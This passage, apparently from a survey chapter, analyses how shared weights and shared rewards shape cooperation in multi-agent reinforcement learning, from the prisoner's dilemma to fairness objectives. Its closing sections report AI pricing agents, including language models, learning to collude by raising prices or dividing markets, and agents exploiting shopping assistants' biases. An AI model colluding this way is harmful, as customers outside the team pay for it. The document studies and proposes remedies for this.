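Counting idle choices would make these agents look like the waiting cook in Asymmetric Advantages. Biswas and colleagues' measure would also miss their contribution, because it detects facts that one agent's action makes true. An agent that leaves the last apple on a patch helps its teammates by keeping a fact true that picking the apple could have made false.

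## The prisoner's dilemma with own and with summed payoffs

Mao and Perrault gave every team a shared reward, so their experiments cannot show what shared weights do when each agent has its own reward. The prisoner's dilemma can separate the effects of shared weights and shared reward, because each player has its own payoff and a developer can train the players either on their own payoffs or on the sum.

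The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. Each prisoner does better, whatever the other does, by confessing, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". In the version below, each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

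| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

Two agents that share the weights of one unlabelled policy have to behave alike, so both do best by cooperating. But training finds this solution only if it takes into account that a change to the weights also changes the other agent.

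### Two effects of one change

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

Its slope is −1 − q with respect to p and 4 − p with respect to q. With shared weights q equals p, so a small rise in p affects agent 1's payoff in two ways:

- through its own action: −1 − p
- through its copy's action: 4 − p
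- in total: 3 − 2p

Cooperating more often always lowers an agent's payoff, but its copy doing the same raises that payoff by more. The net effect is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so training that followed it would raise p to 1, and both agents would earn 3.

Ordinary training on own payoffs follows only −1 − p. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves this for agents that share a network but have individual rewards. On average, each update is the one that would improve a randomly chosen agent's reward if all the others kept their current policy, but the others change too because they use the same weights. At p = 0.5, for example, each agent's expected payoff is 2.25. Lowering p to 0.4 would raise an agent's payoff if its partner stayed at 0.5, but both agents change, so the expected payoff of each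 falls to 2.04. Further updates lower p until both agents always defect.

When each agent receives its own payoff, the REINFORCE rule omits the other effect because it multiplies the push from each agent's action by that agent's reward alone. Suppose both agents are equally likely to cooperate or defect, and on one try agent 1 cooperates and earns 0 while agent 2 defects and earns 5. The cooperator's push is multiplied by 0, so the shared network becomes more likely to defect. If both agents instead receive the total of 5, the two pushes cancel, as they did for the taxis. The direction of learning then depends on the tries in which both agents act alike. Mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and mutual defection a total of 2, so the network moves towards cooperation.

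*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) proves that in a symmetric game, training both copies' actions on one agent's payoff is equivalent to training them on their summed payoffs. Two copies of one policy have the same expected payoff, so whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the total. A developer can therefore get the effect of summed payoffs without changing the reward, by using each agent's payoff to reinforce its copy's actions as well as its own.

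Aghajohari and colleagues included such an update when training agents on a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move. Without the update, agents also learned to copy but defected in the first round, so two of them playing each other would never cooperate.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) considers agents that are only partly copies of each other. Each agent's probability of cooperating depends on its own parameter plus γ times the other agent's, so the agents are separate at γ = 0 and always have the same policy at γ = 1. If both start at even odds of cooperating, a change in one agent's parameter affects its own payoff in proportion to −1.5 + 3.5γ. Once γ exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), the agents drift towards cooperation even though each follows only its own payoff, because each agent's gradient includes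 its influence on the other's policy. Ordinary training leaves this influence out.

### The four combinations

With separate weights and summed payoffs, the reward is

2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq

Its slope with respect to p is 3 − 2q, which is at least 1. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate whatever agent 2 does, and vice versa. The table shows the outcome of policy-gradient training in all four cases.

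| | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoffs** | Both defect and earn 1 each | Both defect and earn 1 each |
| **Summed payoffs** | Both cooperate and earn 3 each | Both cooperate and earn 3 each |

In this game the reward alone determines the result. Sharing weights neither causes cooperation nor prevents it.

Language models show the same pattern in longer games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models by having each play against itself, with each side rewarded for its own payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than a pure defector and drifted towards defection. One version of this training ended with 1.0 points per round, whereas a method designed to encourage reciprocity reached 2.96. The models had learned from human writing about cooperation,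 but this did not protect them. (Piche and colleagues hid the game's name and called the two actions A and B, so that the models could not simply recall the standard advice.)

They also built a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Models trained on their own payoffs told each other their hands honestly, but then both asked for all the coins, so the coins were split evenly and each player averaged 27.5 points. Models trained on the sum learned to give all the coins to whoever valued them more, and averaged 49.9 points out of a possible 50.

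The models trained on the sum did badly against models that were each trained on their own payoff, averaging 17.5 points to their opponents' 50.6. An agent that has learned to value its partner's points as much as its own will keep giving points away to a partner that values only its own. The reciprocity method, which keeps the payoffs separate, produced agents that lost more narrowly to the same kind of opponent, 26.2 to 30.0. They averaged 41.6 with each other, less than the models trained on the sum, and two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

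### When exploitation raises the total

Summing payoffs leads to mutual cooperation only if mutual cooperation has the highest total. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 8 and the others stay the same. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. But the agents now earn a total of 8 when one exploits the other, compared with 6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. The optimal joint policy is for one agent to always cooperate and earn 0 while the other always defects and earns 8.

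Agents with separate weights can learn to do this. Their summed payoff is 2 + 6p + 6q − 8pq, so the slope for agent 1 is 6 − 8q. Agent 1 therefore raises the total by cooperating less if agent 2 cooperates more than 75% of the time, and by cooperating more if agent 2 cooperates less than 75% of the time. The point where both cooperate 75% of the time is a saddle, as in the XOR game, so their cooperation rates move apart until one agent always cooperates and the other always defects.

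Agents that share one unlabelled policy must cooperate with the same probability, p. Raising p changes each agent's expected payoff at a rate of −1 − 4p through its own action and 7 − 4p through its copy's, for a total of 6 − 8p. This total is zero at p = 0.75, the value the general two-action formula also gives, so the best symmetric policy defects a quarter of the time. Each agent then expects 3.25, for a combined 6.5. In a single game, both agents cooperate with probability 56%, one exploits the other with probability 38%, and both defect with probability 6%.

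| Training | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs, separate or shared weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summed payoffs, shared weights | 3.25 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| Summed payoffs, separate weights | 8 or 0 | 0 or 8 | 8 |

Here, unlike in the original game, sharing weights changes the result. It lowers the total payoff by 1.5 but keeps one agent from always being exploited. As the theorem of Emmons and colleagues implies, neither agent can raise the total by changing its own policy while the other cooperates 75% of the time. Either could raise its own payoff from 3.25 to 6.25 by always defecting, so the policy is stable only as long as the agents are rewarded for the total.

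The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" if no way of independently randomizing their choices would make both players better off than mutual cooperation. In a symmetric game, this requires the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the exploiter's payoff and the victim's. The original game meets this condition, because 3 is more than (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, but the new one doesn't, because (8 + 0)/2 = 4 is more than 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game stops being pure once the exploiter's payoff exceeds 6. The encyclopedia traces the distinction to Kuhn and Moresi (1995), in *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*.

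The players can do better still if they can link their choices. If a fair coin decided which of them defects, each would have an expected payoff of 4. The random hands in Trust-and-Split have a similar effect. The highest total there also requires one player to take everything in each round, but each player is equally likely to be the one who values the coins more, so the gains even out over many rounds. In the 8, 3, 1, 0 game, the gains stay uneven once two separate networks have settled into their roles, because the same one defects every time.

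### Nine hundred agents on one network

A much larger experiment seems to contradict the conclusion that shared weights make no difference in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee trained 900 agents on one shared network. They found that cooperation collapsed under some conditions and attributed the collapse to the shared network.

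The agents occupy a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges join. At every step, each agent chooses one action and plays it in a prisoner's dilemma with each of its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that exploits a cooperator gets 1 + D and its victim gets −D, so a higher D increases both the temptation to exploit and the victim's loss. Each agent's reward is its own average payoff over the four games.

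All the agents use the same Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Its input is the agent's own last action and those of its four neighbours. An agent usually chooses the action with the higher estimate, but its choices become more random as a setting called the temperature rises. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature over 95,000 training steps and then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without further learning. Their measure of exploration, B, is the average temperature during the first half of training. They ran each configuration with 30 random seeds.

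Cooperation fell steadily as B or D increased. At D = 0.25, it stayed fairly high until B reached about 0.2 and then declined. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave nearly the same curves. Since training stayed numerically stable, Weng and Lee conclude that "the failure is representational, not algorithmic". In their account, agents in different situations produce conflicting updates to one network, which can then no longer distinguish states that call for cooperation from those that call for defection.

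They support this account with two interventions. In the first, they split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As B increased, the highest D at which cooperation survived first fell, as it had with one network, then partly recovered. In the second, they kept the single network and gave it the current temperature and training progress as inputs. Adding only the temperature helped a little at low exploration and hurt at high exploration, while adding only the progress signal helped within a narrow range. With both, cooperation rose slightly with exploration instead of falling.

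### Representation or incentives

Weng and Lee argue that incentives cannot explain the collapse because cooperation fell even when they held the payoffs fixed. But each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff, and in this game defecting earns D more than cooperating at every step, whatever the neighbours do. Defecting earns 1 + D instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −D against a defector. Training on own payoffs should therefore lead to defection, so the result that needs explaining is the cooperation at low exploration.

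Repetition can explain cooperation, because an agent that defects now may lose its neighbours' cooperation later. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two players that share one table of action values, receive their own payoffs and remember only the previous round. It proves that, with high probability, the players move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if exploration and learning steps are small enough and the initial value estimates are suitably optimistic. Under this rule, they cooperate after any round in which they both did the same thing and defect after any other.

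With Weng and Lee's payoffs, an agent that defects once against a partner who follows this rule gains D immediately. In the next round both defect, so the agent earns 0 instead of 1, and then both return to cooperation. If a reward in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, cooperating is better as long as D is less than γ. Weng and Lee set γ to 0.99, so without exploration nearly any D below 1 would allow cooperation.

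Exploration weakens this incentive. If the partner takes the opposite of its intended action with probability ε, a cooperator will sometimes suffer a defection anyway, and a defector will sometimes escape the consequences. Putting Weng and Lee's payoffs into Bertrand and colleagues' equations shows that cooperation pays only if D is below

γ(1 − 2ε)² / [1 + 2εγ(1 − 2ε)]

With γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.55 when ε is 10%, 0.29 when it is 20% and 0.13 when it is 30%. The highest D that allows cooperation therefore falls as exploration rises, even though the payoffs in the table never change. Weng and Lee found the same pattern. Their numbers are not directly comparable with these, because their agents have four neighbours and explore differently, but the pattern can arise without a failure of representation.

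Bertrand and colleagues' experiments also support this. Their players often learned to cooperate when exploration was low, but never did at ε = 0.2, in 100 runs at each learning rate. For the payoffs in those experiments, the equations put the limit at about 0.26, so learning failed somewhat before the incentive to cooperate disappeared. The players' table stores a separate number for each action in each situation, so it has no learned features that could become entangled.

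Weng and Lee's experiment with ten groups is weaker evidence than it first appears. They defined collapse as cooperation below 55% for the single network but below 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. If sharing one network were the main obstacle to cooperation, the groups should have cooperated more than the single network. We can still compare the shapes of the two curves, but a group that cooperates 20% of the time counts as a success, even though a single network would count as a failure at 50%.

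A shortage of network capacity is also an unlikely cause. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 situations, so the network has to learn 64 values, and it has about 770 weights. When Weng and Lee made the network wider, cooperation rose at low exploration but still collapsed at high exploration. They also found that the network's internal features for cooperation and defection overlapped more after the collapse. This overlap could be a result of defection as easily as a cause of it, since defecting in almost every situation requires little distinction between situations.

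Adding state information raised cooperation without changing the payoffs, which is better evidence for their view, but it does not rule out an explanation based on incentives. Defecting may be the better choice while neighbours act randomly, and cooperating may be better once they become predictable. A network that cannot observe the temperature or the stage of training has to learn one rule for both periods from a mixture of old and new experience. With the extra inputs, it can learn a different rule for each. On this reading, the network lacked information it needed to respond to changing incentives, and ten separate networks would have lacked it too.

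One of Weng and Lee's measurements does not fit an explanation based only on incentives. If exploration had only removed the future benefit of cooperating, the network's value estimate for defection should have been about 0.25 higher than its estimate for cooperation at D = 0.25, but they report that the average gap approached zero. Cooperation may have kept some future benefit, or the network may have become worse at estimating small differences between large long-run values. The second explanation would be a learning failure, though not necessarily one caused by sharing.

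Small gaps also make the measured cooperation sensitive to the temperature used in testing, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. At that temperature, an agent that values cooperation 0.1 above defection still defects 27% of the time. Weng and Lee ran a further test meant to remove this randomness, but they describe it as setting the temperature to 1, which would make the choices more random under their formula.

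The most direct way to separate the two explanations, which Weng and Lee did not try, would be to keep the network and the exploration the same but add to each agent's reward its neighbours' payoffs from the games they play with it. Switching from defection to cooperation would then raise the total in each game by exactly 1, whatever the neighbour did and however large D was, so cooperation would be worthwhile without the threat of future defection. If cooperation still collapsed under heavy exploration, the learning would have to be the cause. If it survived, the original collapse happened mainly because each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff.

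## When the shared reward is not social welfare

Suppose ten drones are searching for a lost hiker, and everyone affected cares only about how soon a drone finds the hiker, not which one does. If the shared reward falls with every minute of searching, it measures what matters to everyone. Any policy that raises the reward is then better for everyone, so the only possible failure is that training doesn't find the best policy.

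In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, the team's highest total reward can come from one agent getting 8 and the other getting 0. If the agents work for two different people, one of those people may then get nothing. A team can also earn its reward at the expense of people outside it, as a cartel does, and splitting the reward equally within the team doesn't help those outsiders.

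### Social welfare functions

A developer can train agents directly on a social welfare function, which scores everyone's payoffs together. The main candidates, for people with payoffs u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, are:

- The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- The minimum is the payoff of the worst-off person.
- The Nash product is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which network engineers call proportional fairness.
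- Generalised Gini welfare ranks the payoffs from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-off person counts most.
- Alpha-fairness adds up u^(1 − α)/(1 − α) over all the people, or log u when α is 1.

Alpha-fairness equals the utilitarian sum at α = 0 and proportional fairness at α = 1, and it approaches the minimum as α grows.

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a welfare function fair if it meets three conditions. It must not depend on who receives which payoff, it must rise if someone gains and nobody loses, and it must rise when a better-off person transfers some payoff to a worse-off one. The sum of payoffs fails the third condition because a transfer leaves it unchanged. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement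 Learning*, point out that the sum also ranks payoffs of 10 and 0 above payoffs of 4 and 4. The minimum payoff fails the second condition because it is the same for payoffs of 3 and 3 as for payoffs of 3 and 8.

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) propose four axioms for ranking policies and prove that only the Nash product, or a rescaling that keeps its rankings, satisfies them all. The most distinctive axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's payoffs under the two. Multiplying one person's payoffs by 100 then doesn't change the ranking, which is useful when payoffs come in different units. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords, each of which counted as a separate person's payoff. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum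 switched to gathering swords and ignored gems, while an agent trained on the Nash product kept roughly the same balance.

The Nash product does, however, depend on where zero is set. In the 8, 3, 1, 0 game, the product is 9 for mutual cooperation and 0 for exploitation. If both people also receive a fixed income of 10, the products become 13 × 13 = 169 and 18 × 10 = 180, so exploitation scores higher. Adding the same constant to every payoff never changes a ranking by the sum or the minimum. A developer who uses the Nash product must therefore decide what counts as getting nothing, which the axioms don't specify.

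### Scoring the prisoner's dilemma

The table shows scores for four ways of playing the 8, 3, 1, 0 game. In the last one, the agents take turns exploiting each other, so each averages 4 per round.

| Behaviour | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always exploits the other | 8 and 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Best symmetric policy, in expectation | 3.25 and 3.25 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 10.6 |
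| Taking turns, on average | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The sum is the same for permanent exploitation and taking turns. The minimum and the Nash product are both highest for taking turns and lowest for exploitation. Generalised Gini welfare is higher for mutual cooperation than for exploitation only if the worse-off person has more than 5/8 of the total weight. The same is true of alpha-fairness only if α exceeds about 0.29.

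Sharing an unlabelled policy guarantees both agents the same expected payoff, at a cost of 1.5 in total reward. But the shared weights are not really to blame for this cost. Suppose the agents have separate policies, choose independently in a single round, and train to raise the lower of their two expected payoffs. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, the lower payoff is

1 + 3(p + q) − 4pq − 4|p − q|

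For a fixed p + q, a difference of d between the two probabilities adds d² to the objective through the term in pq and subtracts 4d through the last term. Since d is at most 1, the agents do best with equal probabilities, and they end up cooperating 75% of the time, as they would with shared weights. Training on the product of their expected payoffs leads to the same point, so sharing a policy doesn't lower the maximum of either objective.

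Agents can avoid the loss if they play repeatedly and remember the previous round. Each tosses a coin to choose its move until one cooperates and the other defects, and from then on each switches its move every round. Both agents can follow this rule with the same weights. On average, they play alike for one round before they first differ, which reduces their total reward by 4. They then earn the maximum total of 8 per round, shared equally over time.

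Learning agents may not discover such a rule. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which two to ten agents compete for one prize. An agent that reaches it alone gets the full value. If several arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if all of them do, they get nothing. Agents that learned separately from their own rewards took turns less well than agents that acted at random, scoring 34% to 74% lower on one measure of alternation. Yet their scores on an ordinary measure of fairness often exceeded 0.9. That measure compares total rewards, so it doesn't distinguish an orderly rotation from a sequence in which one agent wins 50 times in a row and then loses 50 times.

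The shared reward in this experiment didn't favour fairness, so the results don't show what one that did would achieve. People can take turns in a related two-player game. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which some pairs came close to perfect alternation when they could see each other moving towards the prize.

### Equal chances and equal results

The best symmetric policy gives each agent 3.25 only in expectation. In any one round there is a 38% chance that one agent gets 8 and the other gets 0. If we work out the minimum separately for each possible result and then average, the policy scores

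(9/16) × 3 + (6/16) × 0 + (1/16) × 1 = 1.75

Mutual cooperation scores 3 on this measure because it gives both agents 3 every time. The Nash product changes in the same way, averaging 5.1 for the best symmetric policy and 9 for mutual cooperation. Which policy ranks higher therefore depends on whether the developer applies the welfare function before or after chance decides the result.

Fan and colleagues argue for applying it afterwards. They compare a policy that gives 1 to one of two users, chosen by a coin toss, with a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The coin toss has marginally higher expected payoffs, but it always leaves one user with nothing.

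Agents with equal expected payoffs can still end up with very unequal ones. Before training, two separate networks with random starting weights are equally likely to become the exploiter in the 8, 3, 1, 0 game, so each has an expected payoff of 4. After training, the same agent loses every round. The best symmetric policy spreads payoffs much more evenly because it makes a fresh random choice each round. Over 100 rounds, the two agents' average payoffs would typically differ by only about 0.4. The difference between equal expected and equal actual payoffs therefore matters most when a decision is rare or its effects are permanent.

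*Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021) proves that shared weights equalise expected rewards in much larger games too. The proof assumes that the agents are identical and their starting positions are interchangeable. If two agents swap starting positions, they also swap everything that happens to them afterwards, so each has the same chance of any given reward when averaged over all starting positions. The proof doesn't cover a network with agent labels.

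Their experiment has three pursuers chasing one evader. When the pursuers had separate networks and shared the reward for a capture, they caught the evader even when they moved at half its speed. Two of them herded it towards the third, which made most of the captures. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did much worse as soon as they lost their speed advantage. Sharing weights spread the captures evenly but prevented the pursuers from taking different roles, so the team's success rate dropped steeply once their speed fell below 0.9 of the evader's. A milder method kept the networks separate and penalised the pursuers for acting differently. It made the captures more even, with little or no drop in the success rate until the pursuers' speed fell below 0.8 of the evader's.

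The original division of work was not obviously unfair to anyone. If one person owns all three pursuers, that person loses nothing when the same pursuer makes every capture. If the pursuers had different owners and each capture paid a bounty only to the capturing pursuer's owner, the division would be unfair to the owners of the two herders. Counting rewards per agent measures fairness only if those rewards correspond to benefits for different people.

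### Training on a fair objective

The same issue arises in Cleanup, where three cleaners in Mao and Perrault's team of language models ate nothing. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents on proportional fairness instead of the sum of rewards. Their agents were small networks with separate weights, and each episode lasted 100 steps.

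The change affects how much each agent's gains count in the update. Under the sum, an extra apple counts the same whoever eats it. Under proportional fairness, the method divides each agent's advantage by that agent's current expected reward. If one agent's expected reward is 16 apples and another's is 4, an extra apple for the second counts four times as much.

By the end of training, the team trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar numbers. The team trained on the sum ate about 40. Only two of its agents harvested, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, on a scale from 0, when all seven agents eat equally, to 0.86, when one agent eats everything.

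The sum is the number of apples, so the policy that gathered 120 also scored higher on the sum, but training on the sum failed to find it. The comparison is therefore evidence about training more than about whether fairness itself makes everyone better off. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the sum get stuck in poor roles because each gets credit for apples that others would eat whatever it did. Proportional fairness reduces this problem by giving less weight to the agents that already eat the most.

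They also varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' logarithmic returns compared with its own. A weight of 0.7 produced the most apples. Full weight, which gives every agent the same objective, produced the fewest apples and the least equal shares, though shares were fairly equal in all the teams, with Gini coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. So even when the shared objective was fair, the agents learned better with some extra weight on their own results.

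A comparison is more informative when both sides use a better training method. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) combined alpha-fairness with HAPPO and HATRPO, which update agents one at a time. They prove that the guarantees for the idealised version of those methods carry over to the fair objective if rewards are positive and agents can observe the full situation. The update divides each agent's advantage by its expected reward raised to the power α. For the agents expecting 16 and 4 apples, the second agent's gains count twice as much as the first's at α = 0.5, four times as much at α = 1 and eight times as much at α = 1.5.

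They compared these three values with the sum, using the same training methods, in 500-step episodes of Cleanup and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, agents trained on the fair values ate slightly more apples and shared them more equally. In Cleanup, they also shared more equally but ate barely more apples in total. The threefold difference in the earlier experiment therefore probably arose mostly because training on the sum did poorly there. The new methods also did not clearly improve on the earlier fair method, which seemed to do better than the new ones in Cleanup.

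Higher values of α usually produced more equal shares, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. The objective then depends mainly on the agents doing worst, so the whole team receives erratic updates if those agents explore badly or get stuck. In Cleanup, the HAPPO-based version with α = 1.5 had large drops in the number of apples during training.

### The case for the plain sum

Equality can reduce the total reward. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose the first job earns 4 per hour of machine time and the second earns 1.

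| Objective | First job's share of time | Earnings per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| Proportional fairness | 50% | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 20% | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 |

Maximising the minimum gives up 60% of the total to make the two owners equal. If the earnings are money, both owners can do better than under either of the fair objectives. The machine can run the first job all the time, and that job's owner can pay the other owner 1.5 per hour, leaving them with 2.5 and 1.5. The sum is a sensible target whenever someone can and will divide the proceeds afterwards. It is much harder to defend when the payoffs are things that people can't hand over, such as hours of waiting or a risk of injury.

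The sum is also fairly harmless when a team makes many small decisions that favour different people at different times. Someone who is as likely to gain as to lose from each decision will do best in the long run under the policy with the highest total. This argument fails if the same people lose each time. Fan and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries and so consistently neglects hard-to-reach places.

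Summing payoffs also makes computation easier. Ju and colleagues note that maximising the summed payoffs of several people is the same problem as maximising one person's reward, so all the usual methods apply. These methods work backwards from the last step, adding the reward at each step to the value of what follows. This works for a sum because the total is the same whether one adds up the people or the steps first, but it doesn't work for a product. If one person earns 1 in the first step and the other earns 1 in the second, the product of their payoffs is 0 in each step, but the product of their totals is 1.

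This obstacle is manageable if only expected payoffs matter. Ju and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each person's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so maximizing alpha-fairness becomes a problem with a single peak, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. Maximizing fairness in actual results is much harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest average Nash welfare. Even a simple version, in which an agent hands out items one by one to people who value them differently, contains a problem already known to be this hard.

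Fair results also require memory. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n users, chosen at random, receives 1. The agent must then give 1 to every user except one. An agent that remembers who received the first 1 leaves that user out, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent without memory has to guess whom to leave out. It guesses correctly one time in n, and otherwise leaves someone with nothing.

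Mandal and Gan also study learning in an unknown environment. They measure how far a learner falls short of the best policy over training, and prove that this shortfall grows exponentially with the number of people under the Nash product but not under the minimum or generalised Gini welfare. Much of that growth comes from the scale of the product, so it is not by itself a strong reason to avoid the Nash product. If each person can earn up to 10, the product for six people can be as large as a million. Ju and colleagues use the sum of logarithms, which has the same best policy, and their bound grows only polynomially. They must assume that everyone's payoff stays above some positive level, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

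### Two sellers and their customers

Fairness within a team does not help people outside it. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. At a price P, customers buy 10 − P units in total, so if the sellers offer Q units in total, the price is 10 − Q. The customers' benefit, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals Q²/2.

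If the sellers compete, each chooses its quantity to maximise its own profit. Seller 1 earns q₁(10 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (10 − q₂)/2. The same holds for seller 2, so in equilibrium each offers 10/3 units. If a developer instead trains both sellers' agents on joint profit, they maximise Q(10 − Q), which is highest when the total quantity Q is 5.

| | Quantity | Price | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
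|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 6.67 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Both maximise joint profit | 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Both maximise total welfare | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Training on joint profit raises the sellers' combined profit by 2.8 and costs their customers 9.7. Each seller now earns 12.5 instead of 11.1, so every welfare function that covers only the two sellers increases. Replacing the sum with the minimum or the Nash product would not change this result.

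Shared weights don't prevent the sellers from maximizing joint profit either. Joint profit is highest when each seller offers 2.5 units, so a single unlabelled network can represent the best joint policy without any randomness. Joint profit has only one peak as the common quantity varies, so gradient training with small enough steps would find it. This game has none of the difficulties that keep a team from its best policy in the XOR game or the climbing game. Here, those difficulties would have protected the customers.

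Customers are protected because the sellers face something like a prisoner's dilemma. When both offer 2.5 units, a seller that raises its quantity to 3.75 earns 14.1 and leaves its rival with 9.4. If each agent learns from its own profit, both therefore drift back to 10/3 units, even with shared weights, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A shared reward removes the dilemma and the competition that kept the price down.

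### Collusion between separate agents

Competing companies don't normally train their agents on joint profit, and an agreement to do so would look much like a cartel. But agents can learn to keep prices high even when each is rewarded only for its own profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it autonomous algorithmic collusion when algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. It credits Calvano and colleagues with showing in 2020 that Q-learning agents can learn such prices when they compete repeatedly. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

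Repetition can let sellers keep prices high, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because a seller that undercuts its rival today may face lower prices tomorrow. For the sellers this is successful cooperation, and a researcher who looked only at their profits would count it as such. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of high prices between Q-learning agents depends on when the agents make decisions and what they can observe.

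Language models can collude by dividing a market as well as by raising prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products over many rounds. The firms had persistent memory and could not talk to each other, yet they specialised in different products. Unlike collusion on quantities between the two sellers, dividing a market requires agents to take different roles. A shared policy without agent labels could therefore struggle to do it, but models that remember different histories would not.

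Colluding parties can cause this harm even if they aren't competitors. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso on markets where language models shop for consumers. The platform and the sellers each learn to exploit the shopping agents' biases, and their strategies reinforce each other without any agreement.

Similar concerns have reached the courts. In June 2026, a group of California consumers filed a proposed class action alleging that gas station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, used an AI pricing tool to inflate pump prices (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). In October, a federal lawsuit accused McDonald's of using AI tools to fix menu prices (Claims Journal, *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions*, 2026). Because these are allegations, they are evidence that people are concerned about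 such tools but don't establish what the tools did.

### Counting the people outside the team

One remedy is to include outsiders in the reward. Suppose the two sellers' agents train on joint profit plus λ times consumer surplus. They then maximise Q(10 − Q) + λQ²/2, and the best quantity is

Q = 10/(2 − λ)

With λ = 0 the total quantity is 5, as under the cartel. With λ = 1/2 it is 6.67, the same as under competition, and with λ = 1 it is 10, which maximises total welfare. Half weight on the customers is therefore enough to undo the damage from the shared reward. With λ = 1 the price is zero and the sellers earn nothing, so a developer who also cares about the sellers' income would need to choose a smaller λ or find another way to pay them.

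This remedy depends on knowing who the outsiders are and how much they gain or lose. The formula for consumer surplus is exact only because the example specifies what customers would pay at every quantity. Real sellers see what people buy only at the prices the sellers have tried, and have to estimate demand at other prices. They also have little reason to adopt such a reward voluntarily, since it lowers their profit.

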